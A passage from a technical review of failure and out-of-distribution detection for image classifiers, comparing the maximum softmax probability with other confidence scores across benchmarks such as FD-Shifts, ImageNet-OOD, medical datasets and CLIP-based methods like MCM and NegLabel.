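ConfidNet detected its own classifier's errors better, but that classifier made more errors. Monte Carlo dropout has the better AURC on both datasets, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10. A method can even improve its AUROC by making the classifier less accurate, if the new errors are easy to detect.

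Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. In the example with five images, an error in first place would add 0.457 to the AURC before multiplying by 1,000, and an error in last place only 0.04. On CIFAR-10, they found that one method had higher accuracy and a better AUROC for errors than another, but a worse AURC because of a few confident mistakes on ambiguous or mislabeled images.

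Their team included three of Jaeger's four authors. Their replacement, the AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images instead of the number of accepted ones. An error in first place then adds 0.20 and one in last place still adds 0.04. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ and an AUROC for errors of $A$, the new measure is

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - A)\,a\,(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

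The second term is the risk from the classifier's errors under a perfect ranking, and the first is the risk that an imperfect ranking adds. If two scores use the same classifier, the one with the better AUROC for errors always has the better AUGRC.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare confidence scores from fields that had rarely tested against each other. They trained classifiers on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three larger datasets. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, CAMELYON-17 contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and BREEDS groups ImageNet classes into 13 broad categories. Besides ordinary test images, the benchmark has three kinds of shift:

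- Subclass shift shows familiar classes in new varieties or settings, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal or slides from another hospital.
- Corruption shift adds 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, to CIFAR images at five strengths.
- New-class shift uses images from another dataset or from classes that the researchers left out of training.

For the new-class tests, they removed the ID images that the classifier got wrong. A detector therefore neither gains nor loses by flagging them.

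They tested the MSP, the maximum logit, entropy, several scores based on Monte Carlo dropout, and three methods that need special training. The last three were ConfidNet; DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain; and a method by DeVries and Taylor that adds a separate confidence output. Most of the comparisons used convolutional networks. A second set used a vision transformer and included the Mahalanobis distance. All logits were 64-bit, so rounding did not worsen the MSP's results.

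The table shows some of the AURCs for the convolutional networks. They are comparable only within a row, because the new-class tests contain many OOD images, each of which counts as an error.

| Training data and test | MSP | Monte Carlo dropout | Maximum logit | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ordinary images | 62.3 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 143 | 101 |
| iWildCam, subclass shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 144 | 88.8 |
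| BREEDS, subclass shift | 175 | 173 | 188 | 176 | 185 |
| CAMELYON-17, ordinary images | 10.1 | 6.93 | 10.1 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| CAMELYON-17, subclass shift | 143 | 151 | 143 | 132 | 218 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 70.2 | 67.0 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 312 | 311 | 318 | 321 | 325 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 533 | 546 | 544 | 552 | 520 |
| CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 318 | 270 | 285 | 291 |

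Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baselines, the MSP and its Monte Carlo dropout version, across a realistic range of failures. These baselines were best or close to best on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes. The contrast is clearest with the maximum logit, which was far worse than the MSP on ordinary iWildCam images. The classifiers behind the two scores were equally accurate, at 76.2%, so the difference came from how well each score ranked the predictions. The AUROC for errors was 89.1% for the MSP and 82.3% for the maximum logit.

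The tissue slides are an exception. On ordinary CAMELYON-17 images, ConfidNet had half the AURC of the MSP, and DeepGamblers did even better. On slides from another hospital, DeepGamblers lost its advantage over the MSP, while ConfidNet kept a smaller one. Results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs, so Jaeger and colleagues averaged over ten runs instead of the usual five.

The maximum logit's best result, 270 against the MSP's 321 on Tiny ImageNet, is weaker evidence than it looks. The two classifiers had accuracies of 73.3% and 75.1%, so the scores came from different networks. Entropy, computed from a classifier with the same 73.3% accuracy, reached 289. The images were also from Liang and colleagues' resized version of Tiny ImageNet, in which Tack and colleagues had found artificial noise, so some of the gain may come from detecting that noise. On CIFAR-10, which involved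 no resizing, the maximum logit did slightly worse than the MSP.

With the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance also did well on new classes and badly on the rest. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 219 on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 238 for the MSP. But it scored 83.4 on corrupted images, compared with 69.0 for the MSP, and 158 on unfamiliar subclasses, compared with 70.0. On ordinary iWildCam images, it scored 188, compared with 86.1 for the MSP.

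Traub and colleagues rescored the benchmark with the AUGRC. The top three of the 13 methods changed on five of the six datasets, so the exact order depends on the measure, but the MSP's position depends on it much less, since still no method beat it consistently. On ordinary iWildCam images, the MSP had an AUGRC of 48.0 and the maximum logit 60.3. By the AUGRC formula, about 28 points of each figure come from the classifier's error rate, and the rest, about 20 for the MSP and 32 for the maximum logit, come from imperfect ranking. On Tiny ImageNet, the maximum logit's lead shrank, with an AUGRC of 195 against the MSP's 203.

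FD-Shifts covers only a few of the post-hoc detectors in the OOD literature. It doesn't include energy, ODIN, nearest neighbors, ViM, ReAct or ASH, so it can't show by itself that these detectors also miss errors.

### Errors on medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reached a similar conclusion with the opposite choice of measure. They rejected risk-coverage curves because they mix the score's quality with the classifier's accuracy. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, is usually more accurate than one network, so its curve is lower even if it is no better at detecting its own errors. They instead used the AUROC for detecting errors, and kept the classifier and its training the same wherever they could.

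The better measure depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a complete system cares how many errors reach patients, whether the classifier avoids the others or the detector catches them. A researcher testing whether a new score ranks predictions better needs to hold the classifier fixed.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on ordinary images from six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, CT scans of organs, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The baseline was the probability of the predicted label, which is the MSP except on the chest and retina tasks. For those two-class tasks, the researchers had moved the cutoff away from 50%, so the predicted label isn't always the more probable one.

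The rivals were Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, ConfidNet and five others:

- DOCTOR uses the sum of the squared probabilities.
- The Laplace approximation and SWAG are two ways of averaging over many plausible settings of the network's weights.
- DUQ uses the distance from an image's features to the class centers.
- TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class.

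None of these methods consistently beat the baseline. Ensembles raised accuracy, for example from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, but did not consistently improve the detection of errors. TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the features of different classes overlapped more. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs, leaving out the three methods that needed separate training, and again found no method that reliably beat the baseline.

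The baseline was far from adequate for a clinic. The AUROC for detecting errors was above 75% on every dataset, which is much better than chance. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on 20% of the correct predictions, the detectors still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. The lack of a consistently better rival is therefore stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that the MSP is good.

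These results concern familiar kinds of images, so they don't measure OOD detection. They show that success at OOD detection is no evidence of success at catching ordinary mistakes, since several of the nine methods had been among the best at OOD detection. Good calibration is no evidence of it either. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models with the same labels and the same ranking, one well calibrated and the other badly overconfident, and both had an AUROC of 82% for detecting errors.

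### A test set with new classes and little change of style

The new-class tests in FD-Shifts can't separate new classes from new styles, because images from a different dataset usually differ in both. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set to measure the effect of new classes with as little covariate shift as possible. ImageNet-1K is the ID dataset, and the OOD images come from the larger ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected and labeled its images in the same way. They chose the classes as follows:

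1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes, along with every broader or narrower class in WordNet, the tree of word meanings on which ImageNet is based. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because it includes the ID class "ice cream".
2. They removed all living things, because the tree sorts them inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, an ID class, but the tree doesn't connect the two.
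3. They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as a new variety of a familiar category. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then a familiar kind of thing.
4. They spent 20 hours selecting classes by eye, dropping those that people can't tell from an ID class, such as "viola" and "violin". They then spent another six hours looking for mislabeled images.

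The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes. The second step makes the test cleaner but narrower, since the test no longer covers unfamiliar animals or plants.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. ASH-B is the version of ASH that sets all the remaining activations to the same value, and Max-Cosine compares the direction of an image's feature vector with that of each class's weight vector. The table gives the mean AUROC, in percent. The first two columns of figures are for new-class detection, where every ImageNet-1K image counts as ID. The last is for failure detection, where the detector should accept only correctly classified images and reject misclassified images and new classes.

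| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

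On OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs from another source, ASH-B leads the MSP by 5.5 points and ViM leads it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B trails the MSP by 0.3 points and ViM no longer leads. The largest gain over the MSP on that dataset is Max-Cosine's 0.9 points.

The two test sets differ in their classes as well as their style, so the comparison doesn't prove that covariate shift produced all of the earlier gains. Yang and colleagues also looked at the images on which the detectors disagreed most, those that the MSP rated as familiar and a newer detector rated as unfamiliar. ViM tended to reject pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to reject pictures that contain text. OpenImage-O has more images from such unusual domains than ImageNet-OOD does, which supports covariate shift as an explanation for the gains.

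The three lowest results probably reflect the experiment's setup as well as the detectors. Yang and colleagues used the settings the detectors' inventors had recommended for ImageNet and didn't adjust them to each of the 13 networks. ReAct scores lower than the MSP even on OpenImage-O in this experiment, although it was one of the best detectors on OpenOOD's ResNet-50.

### Why the maximum logit gains on one goal and loses on the other

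On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit beats the MSP by 0.7 points at detecting new classes and loses by 2.8 points at detecting failures. This is odd at first sight, because the new classes are the same images in both tests and a detector should reject them in both. The difference lies in the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues split the images into three groups and measured how well each score separated them:

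| Group that should score higher, and group that should score lower | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID images, new classes | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Misclassified ID images, new classes | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly classified ID images, misclassified ID images | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

The maximum logit is slightly worse than the MSP at separating correctly classified images from new classes. It does better at new-class detection overall only because it gives higher scores to misclassified images from known classes, which count as ID in that task. Those higher scores make it worse at failure detection, where misclassified images should score low. The same is true of energy.

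This result follows from Hendrycks and colleagues' argument for the maximum logit. When a classifier can't tell a husky from a malamute, the maximum logit stays high and the MSP drops. The classifier is then likely to pick the wrong breed, so the low MSP is a useful warning of an error. Because the maximum logit stays high in such cases, it is better at recognizing familiar objects but worse at detecting doubtful labels.

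The MSP beat the other detectors in all five failure-detection tests that Yang and colleagues ran, including three with sketches, renditions or corrupted photographs of familiar classes. On OpenImage-O, its AUROC was 90.0%, against 88.7% for ViM and 88.3% for ASH-B, which had beaten it there on new classes. These tests include seven detectors missing from the convolutional comparison in FD-Shifts, so they extend Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion to more of the OOD literature.

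### Changes of style can outweigh changes of class

A detector of new classes should accept a sketch of an object from a known class and reject a photograph of an object from a new class. Yang and colleagues tested this with sketches of ImageNet-1K classes as the ID images and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD images, and every detector did worse than chance. The AUROC was 46.4% for the MSP, 41.0% for the maximum logit, 31.8% for ViM and 26.3% for nearest neighbors. OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting had shown a similar drop with mixed ID images.

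The cost is easier to see at a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues set each detector to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images, then counted how many correctly classified images of familiar classes it also rejected:

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
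| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The MSP, maximum logit and energy perform almost equally on ordinary photographs, so a standard benchmark would hardly distinguish them. On corrupted photographs, the MSP rejects more than half of the correct predictions, which is still 12 to 14 percentage points fewer than the other two reject.

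Distance from the training data doesn't by itself explain why the newer detectors react so strongly to style. Because a cartoon may be farther from that data than an ordinary photograph is, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance from its nearest neighbor in ImageNet-1K, using a separate network trained without labels on a different collection of images. They sorted the renditions and the ImageNet-OOD images into 100 groups each by this distance, and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC for each set. For energy, the line for renditions started about 9.5 points higher than the line for new classes. The gap was also statistically significant for ViM and ReAct, but not for the MSP.

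One photograph illustrates the effect and fits the averages, though it proves little by itself. A ResNet-50 correctly labeled a picture of an ostrich with almost complete confidence, and four detectors ranked the picture as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in slightly, the label stayed correct and the MSP was still 98%, higher than for 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Energy now ranked the picture as more familiar than only 83.7% of ImageNet-OOD, and ViM and ReAct both ranked it above about 61%.

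### Detectors on untrained networks

Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks have no training distribution, so no image can be more ID than another. A detector that responds only to learned classes should therefore have an AUROC of about 50% on every test set.

The detectors scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD. They scored above 50% on strongly blurred photographs, which they flagged as OOD, and below 50% on very noisy photographs, which they rated as more familiar than clean ones. They also tended to score below 50% on renditions, again rating them as more familiar. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with untrained Wide ResNets and, for every detector except ViM, with untrained DenseNets.

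Blur and noise change simple statistics of an image, such as how much neighboring pixels differ, and these changes pass through even a random network into its features and logits. A detector can therefore separate two sets of images without any knowledge of their contents, so an AUROC above 50% on corrupted images is not, by itself, evidence that it has recognized anything unfamiliar. Because training changes the features greatly, the experiment doesn't show how much of a trained network's response comes from these statistics. The result on ImageNet-OOD suggests that the new classes don't differ from ImageNet-1K in such simple statistics, which is reassuring about the test set.

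Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about outliers. Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images of familiar classes by more than 10%. The researchers argue that developers should decide whether a model should detect a change of style or cope with it, since many would prefer a model that still works on noisy images or in another hospital.

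### New classes as a goal in their own right

Yang and colleagues point out that some systems need to detect new classes so that they can collect data on them and learn them later. Suppose biologists use a classifier to sort photographs from a wildlife survey and want to know when a species appears that isn't on its list. If foxes are on the list and the classifier mislabels one as a dog, flagging the photograph would waste a biologist's time because the species isn't new. The usual OOD protocol is right for this survey, and the maximum logit's higher scores for misclassified foxes are an advantage.

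Given this reply, FD-Shifts and the medical benchmark show only that the MSP is hard to beat at catching errors, which isn't the evidence the survey's argument requires. In the new-class tests of FD-Shifts, the methods from the OOD literature often beat the MSP, especially when the new images looked nothing like the training data.

However, the reply doesn't restore the large gains. ImageNet-OOD was designed for new-class detection, and under the rules for that goal, the best of eight alternative scores beat the MSP by 0.9 points. OpenOOD's near-OOD results for ImageNet-1K are similar, with a largest gain of 2.15 points. Both results are for post-hoc scores, so training on outliers could still produce larger gains. ImageNet-OOD also contains no animals, so the survey would need its own test.

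Sensitivity to style matters even more for the survey than for someone looking for errors. The survey's cameras will photograph familiar animals in fog, at night and half out of the frame, and a detector that rejects most corrupted photographs would raise so many false alarms that the rare new species would be hard to find among them. The survey should avoid ViM for this reason, but a hospital might prefer it because the same sensitivity could reveal when a scanner has been replaced or has gone out of focus.

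Jaeger and colleagues' criticism of the literature is also still valid, because it concerns whether a paper's test matches its stated purpose. Separating ID from OOD images can be a suitable test of a method meant to find new classes, provided that the two sets differ mainly in their classes. If the method is meant to prevent silent mistakes, the test has to count the mistakes it misses, including those on ordinary images.

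## Where other detectors win and where all classifier scores fail

In the re-evaluations, the MSP was competitive with other scores that mostly used the same classifiers, but these scores could still all do badly. Li and colleagues tested the MSP on 14 networks, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and textures, wildlife and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the MSP also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy each accepted more than 60%.

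Results on text can be even worse. BART, a language model used to classify whether one sentence follows from another, was right 96.3% of the time on its usual data. At the same kind of threshold, the MSP accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs based on image captions, about as many as a random score would. It also accepted 82.6% of pairs from a question-answering dataset. The caption result may not be a failure, because those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data and BART may label them correctly.

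A detector can achieve larger gains when it uses information the classifier's training didn't provide, such as examples of inputs to reject, features from broader training, or the names of other classes.

### Examples of what to reject

Outlier Exposure produced OpenOOD's largest near-OOD gains. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested it and related methods on a practical task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 8,527 leaf photographs. The outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O. The table shows the AUROC against three other sets of images.

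| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy | No | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Independent probability for each class | No | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra "unknown" class | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

On cars and flowers, the MSP was no better than guessing, and switching to energy barely helped. Fine-tuning the network with outliers and keeping the energy score added 42 points on cars and 55 on flowers, while the classifier's average per-class accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.3%. Giving each class an independent probability also helped a lot, without any outliers. These probabilities don't have to sum to one, so all five can be low for a picture of a car.

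Shah ran a small search for each method and reported the best configuration, but the MSP had no settings to tune. That difference is unlikely to explain gains of this size. The MSP's result on flowers is uncertain because a later analysis in the same paper gives 58%. The two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score. Both are poor, and the distance to the nearest training images reached 81% on the same unmodified network, so the network's features already held information about flowers that the MSP didn't use.

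The near-perfect result for an "unknown" class depends on easy test sets, in which nothing looks much like an apple leaf. Li and colleagues tried the same idea on a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of the unknown. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A classifier used in an orchard would need a similar test with a leaf disease missing from its training data.

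### Features from broader training

Many practical classifiers see only one kind of image, such as tissue slides. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this makes OOD detection harder, because whatever all the training images share is useless for telling their classes apart. A simple linear model shows why. Suppose each input is

$$x = y\,a + s$$

where $y$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is everything else. The usual penalty on large weights makes it costly to keep any direction other than $a$, and keeping one doesn't improve the classification. The best model therefore ignores those directions. An unfamiliar input that differs from a familiar one only in them gets exactly the same features, so no score computed from the features can detect it.

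Deep networks keep some of this information, though perhaps not much. Yang and colleagues try to restore it by using DINOv2 as a teacher. They take DINOv2's features, remove the directions that separate the classes, and train the classifier to predict what remains alongside its usual task. The finished classifier runs without the teacher.

The test covered eight datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses, with about a third of the classes in each withheld. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the standard scores were applied without modification. The table gives the mean AUROC for images of a different kind and for the withheld classes.

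| Detector | Different kind of image | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.99% | 73.02% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.21% | 72.35% |
| ViM | 90.81% | 73.70% |
| MSP, with DINOv2 as teacher | 84.32% | 76.62% |
| ViM, with DINOv2 as teacher | 95.32% | 78.03% |
| Mahalanobis on DINOv2's own features | 99.63% | 62.31% |

The Mahalanobis distance beats the MSP by ten points on images of a different kind, and DINOv2's features make that test almost trivial. On withheld classes, however, the best standard score beats the MSP by less than one point, and DINOv2's features do much worse. At a threshold that catches 95% of images from the withheld classes, the MSP wrongly rejects 73% of familiar images and ViM 70%. Yang and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved.

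Withheld classes can be easier to detect in other domains. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, trained networks on 54 categories of plankton and tested 22 detectors using OpenOOD's software. ViM was the best overall:

| OOD images | MSP, AUROC | ViM, AUROC | OOD images accepted: MSP | OOD images accepted: ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
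| 26 other categories of plankton | 94.41% | 96.26% | 35% | 23% |
| Bubbles and particles | 93.54% | 97.57% | 37% | 14% |
| Seven general image datasets | 87.58% | 99.97% | 47% | 0.01% |

The last two columns use the threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar plankton. ViM's advantage is largest on images such as house numbers, which an underwater camera won't photograph, but its advantage on bubbles would matter in a real survey. On unfamiliar plankton, nine of the 21 other detectors beat the MSP, all by less than two points.

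Han and colleagues reported each detector's best result from up to nine networks, chosen by AUROC on the test data, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic, including the MSP's. The benchmark also doesn't separately test blurred or badly lit images of familiar plankton. ViM rejected many such images of familiar objects in the ImageNet-OOD experiments, so its advantage in the sea may be smaller.

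### Maximum concept matching

CLIP was trained on images paired with text, so a detector that uses it can draw on the meaning of class names. CLIP converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between them tends to be high when the phrase describes the image.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies the MSP to these similarities. If $s_k$ is the image's similarity to the name of class $k$, the score is

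$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score. With similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, the score is 0.36 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.58 at $\tau = 0.1$. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that the right value depends on the dataset. On one hard test with similar classes, MCM had an AUROC 13.1 points higher than a baseline that used only visual features.

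MCM has the same blind spot as the MSP, because it compares an image only with the names of familiar classes.

### NegLabel and its successors

NegLabel adds thousands of unrelated words, called negative labels, to the comparison. It takes them from WordNet and chooses words that CLIP places far from the familiar class names. The score is the share of the total that goes to familiar names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{familiar}} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{familiar}} e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_{\text{negative}} e^{s_n/\tau}}$$

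The full method divides the negative labels into random groups, computes this score for each group and averages the results.

Suppose the familiar classes are "cat" and "dog", and "airplane" is the only negative label. The table shows the scores for two photographs, with the similarities already divided by $\tau$.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Airplane | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airplane | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
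| A cat beside a dog | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.997 |

MCM ranks the two photographs in the wrong order, and NegLabel corrects both scores. It lowers the airplane's score because the airplane matches a label outside the list of familiar classes better than any label on it. A tie between familiar classes doesn't lower the other photograph's score, because NegLabel adds those classes' contributions together.

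*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ImageNet-1K, all using CLIP models of the same size. FPR@95 treats ID images as the positives. "Debiased" is the method it proposes.

| Detector | Wildlife | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
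| MSP, fine-tuned CLIP | 87.44% | 79.73% | 79.67% | 79.69% | 81.63% | 69.61% |
| Energy, fine-tuned CLIP | 95.33% | 92.66% | 91.41% | 86.76% | 91.54% | 39.89% |
| MCM | 94.59% | 92.25% | 90.31% | 86.12% | 90.82% | 43.93% |
| NegLabel | 99.49% | 95.49% | 91.64% | 90.22% | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| Debiased | 99.51% | 95.88% | 91.95% | 90.72% | 94.52% | 22.37% |

MCM beats the MSP of a fine-tuned CLIP by nine points without any training on ImageNet, but the energy score on the fine-tuned network does slightly better than MCM. The comparison between MCM and NegLabel is cleaner, since neither changes CLIP. Adding negative labels raises the mean AUROC by 3.4 points and cuts the share of OOD images accepted from 44% to 25%. NegLabel gains least on Places, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than half of images show an ImageNet-1K class.

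The negative labels also help when familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar style. With paintings, cartoons and other renditions as the ID images, MCM's mean AUROC falls to 76.7%, while NegLabel's stays at 94.5%, presumably because a cartoon dog still matches "dog" better than it matches thousands of unrelated words.

NegLabel's gains depend on its vocabulary. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, NegLabel's mean AUROC fell to 89.3%, below MCM's. On wildlife it fell from 99.5% to 86.9%, but on scenes it hardly changed. WordNet includes many species names that a list of common words is likely to omit, so much of NegLabel's success on wildlife probably comes from having suitable names for the unknown classes.

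ZOC, an earlier method described in *NegRefine* (2025), used a caption generator to suggest labels for unfamiliar objects, but ZOC's mean AUROC on the same benchmark was only 81.8%. More recent work tries to choose better negative labels. *NegAS* (2026), which detects unfamiliar objects within a scene, uses a language model to propose negative labels and discards those too close to a familiar class, such as "school bus" or "sofa".

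Peng and colleagues instead correct for bad choices statistically. They treat the vocabulary as a mixture in which a fraction $\pi$ of the words match familiar classes. If $A$ is the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over a group of words, then

$$A_{\text{unrelated}} = \frac{A_{\text{vocabulary}} - \pi A_{\text{matching}}}{1 - \pi}$$

The correction estimates $A_{\text{matching}}$ from slightly altered versions of the familiar names and sets $\pi$ to 0.5. It improves NegLabel's AUROC by only 0.3 points on the main test and by about one point with the list of common words.

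### Classes the model had already seen

The "unknown" classes in these tests are missing from the user's list, but they may have appeared in the model's earlier training data. CLIP was trained on a wide range of images and text, and plants, textures and scenes are common subjects.

Li and colleagues found direct evidence that such exposure matters. They plotted the MSP's AUROC against classification accuracy for 54 networks. Those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD than other networks of nearly the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of classes from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already been trained on the classes used as out-of-distribution examples.

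The gains are still real, because a user who wants to reject ordinary objects outside a short list benefits from a model that can recognize those objects. But the ImageNet tests don't measure how well NegLabel would detect a newly discovered species, which would have no entry in WordNet and perhaps no photograph in CLIP's training data.

Earlier exposure isn't always necessary, however. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays among their eight OOD sources because X-rays lie outside DINOv2's training. If the eight sources count equally, the mean AUROC of 99.63% implies an AUROC of at least 97% on the X-rays. X-rays look nothing like most of the datasets in that experiment, so this is evidence only about far-OOD images.

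### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no score computed from an ordinary classifier can be relied on to detect new classes. Training rewards a classifier only for learning what helps it distinguish its training classes. Feature-based scores then measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is uncertain about the label. Neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution. *Position* (2025), the conference version of the paper, directs this criticism at supervised classifiers in particular.

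Their simplest test of feature-based scores used the network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of just 53.7%. For networks trained on ImageNet-1K, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images. Even the oracle made errors on the harder OOD sets, and they call these errors irreducible. That claim is too strong, because an oracle with curved boundaries might separate some of the images the linear one got wrong.

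In a second experiment, Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, and kept the number of directions that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife. A network may therefore hold the necessary information with no way to tell which part a detector should use.

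Logit-based scores failed in two tests. In the first, a small network trained on cars and trucks had confidence on dogs that was indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. In the second, the scores of ImageNet-1K networks were close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures. The test set may explain part of the second failure, since some of those images contain zebras, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

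### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues consider several remedies and argue that none removes the underlying problem. Combining features and logits, as ViM does, helped on textures but not consistently on wildlife or ImageNet-OOD. If a dog image has the same features as a cat image, it also has the same logits, so combining features and logits adds nothing.

Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about a network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but unfamiliar images don't become less common. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made a Bayesian detector behave more like an ordinary network and perform worse.

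Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%, and the best practical score was well below the oracle.

Generative models estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, which sounds closer to the right question. But the best score is a ratio,

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

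and a model of the training data provides only the denominator. Suppose ID values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD values follow one of the same width centered on 2. A perfect model of the ID data treats −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model centered far to the left treats larger values as less familiar throughout, which raises the AUROC to 92.1%.

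### Does the argument prove too much?

The ratio also suggests a reply to Li and colleagues, who call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Those methods would have to assume something about $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$, as every detector does, because nobody knows in advance what inputs will appear. Classifiers therefore share this problem with other detectors, and the practical question is how often a given detector's assumption holds.

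How useful a classifier's features are for detecting unfamiliar objects varies widely. A network trained only on cars and trucks is unlikely to learn what a dog looks like, but one trained on a thousand varied classes has to learn many features that unfamiliar objects may lack. ASH's far-OOD results on ImageNet-1K show that a classifier can carry a strong signal for detecting outliers without having been trained on any. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

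Some of the scores measure more than doubt about the label. The MSP is much worse at separating OOD images from misclassified ID images than from correctly classified ones, as Li and colleagues' argument implies. But Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors could still distinguish OOD images from the ID images that were hardest to classify, and concluded that the detectors do more than detect misclassifications.

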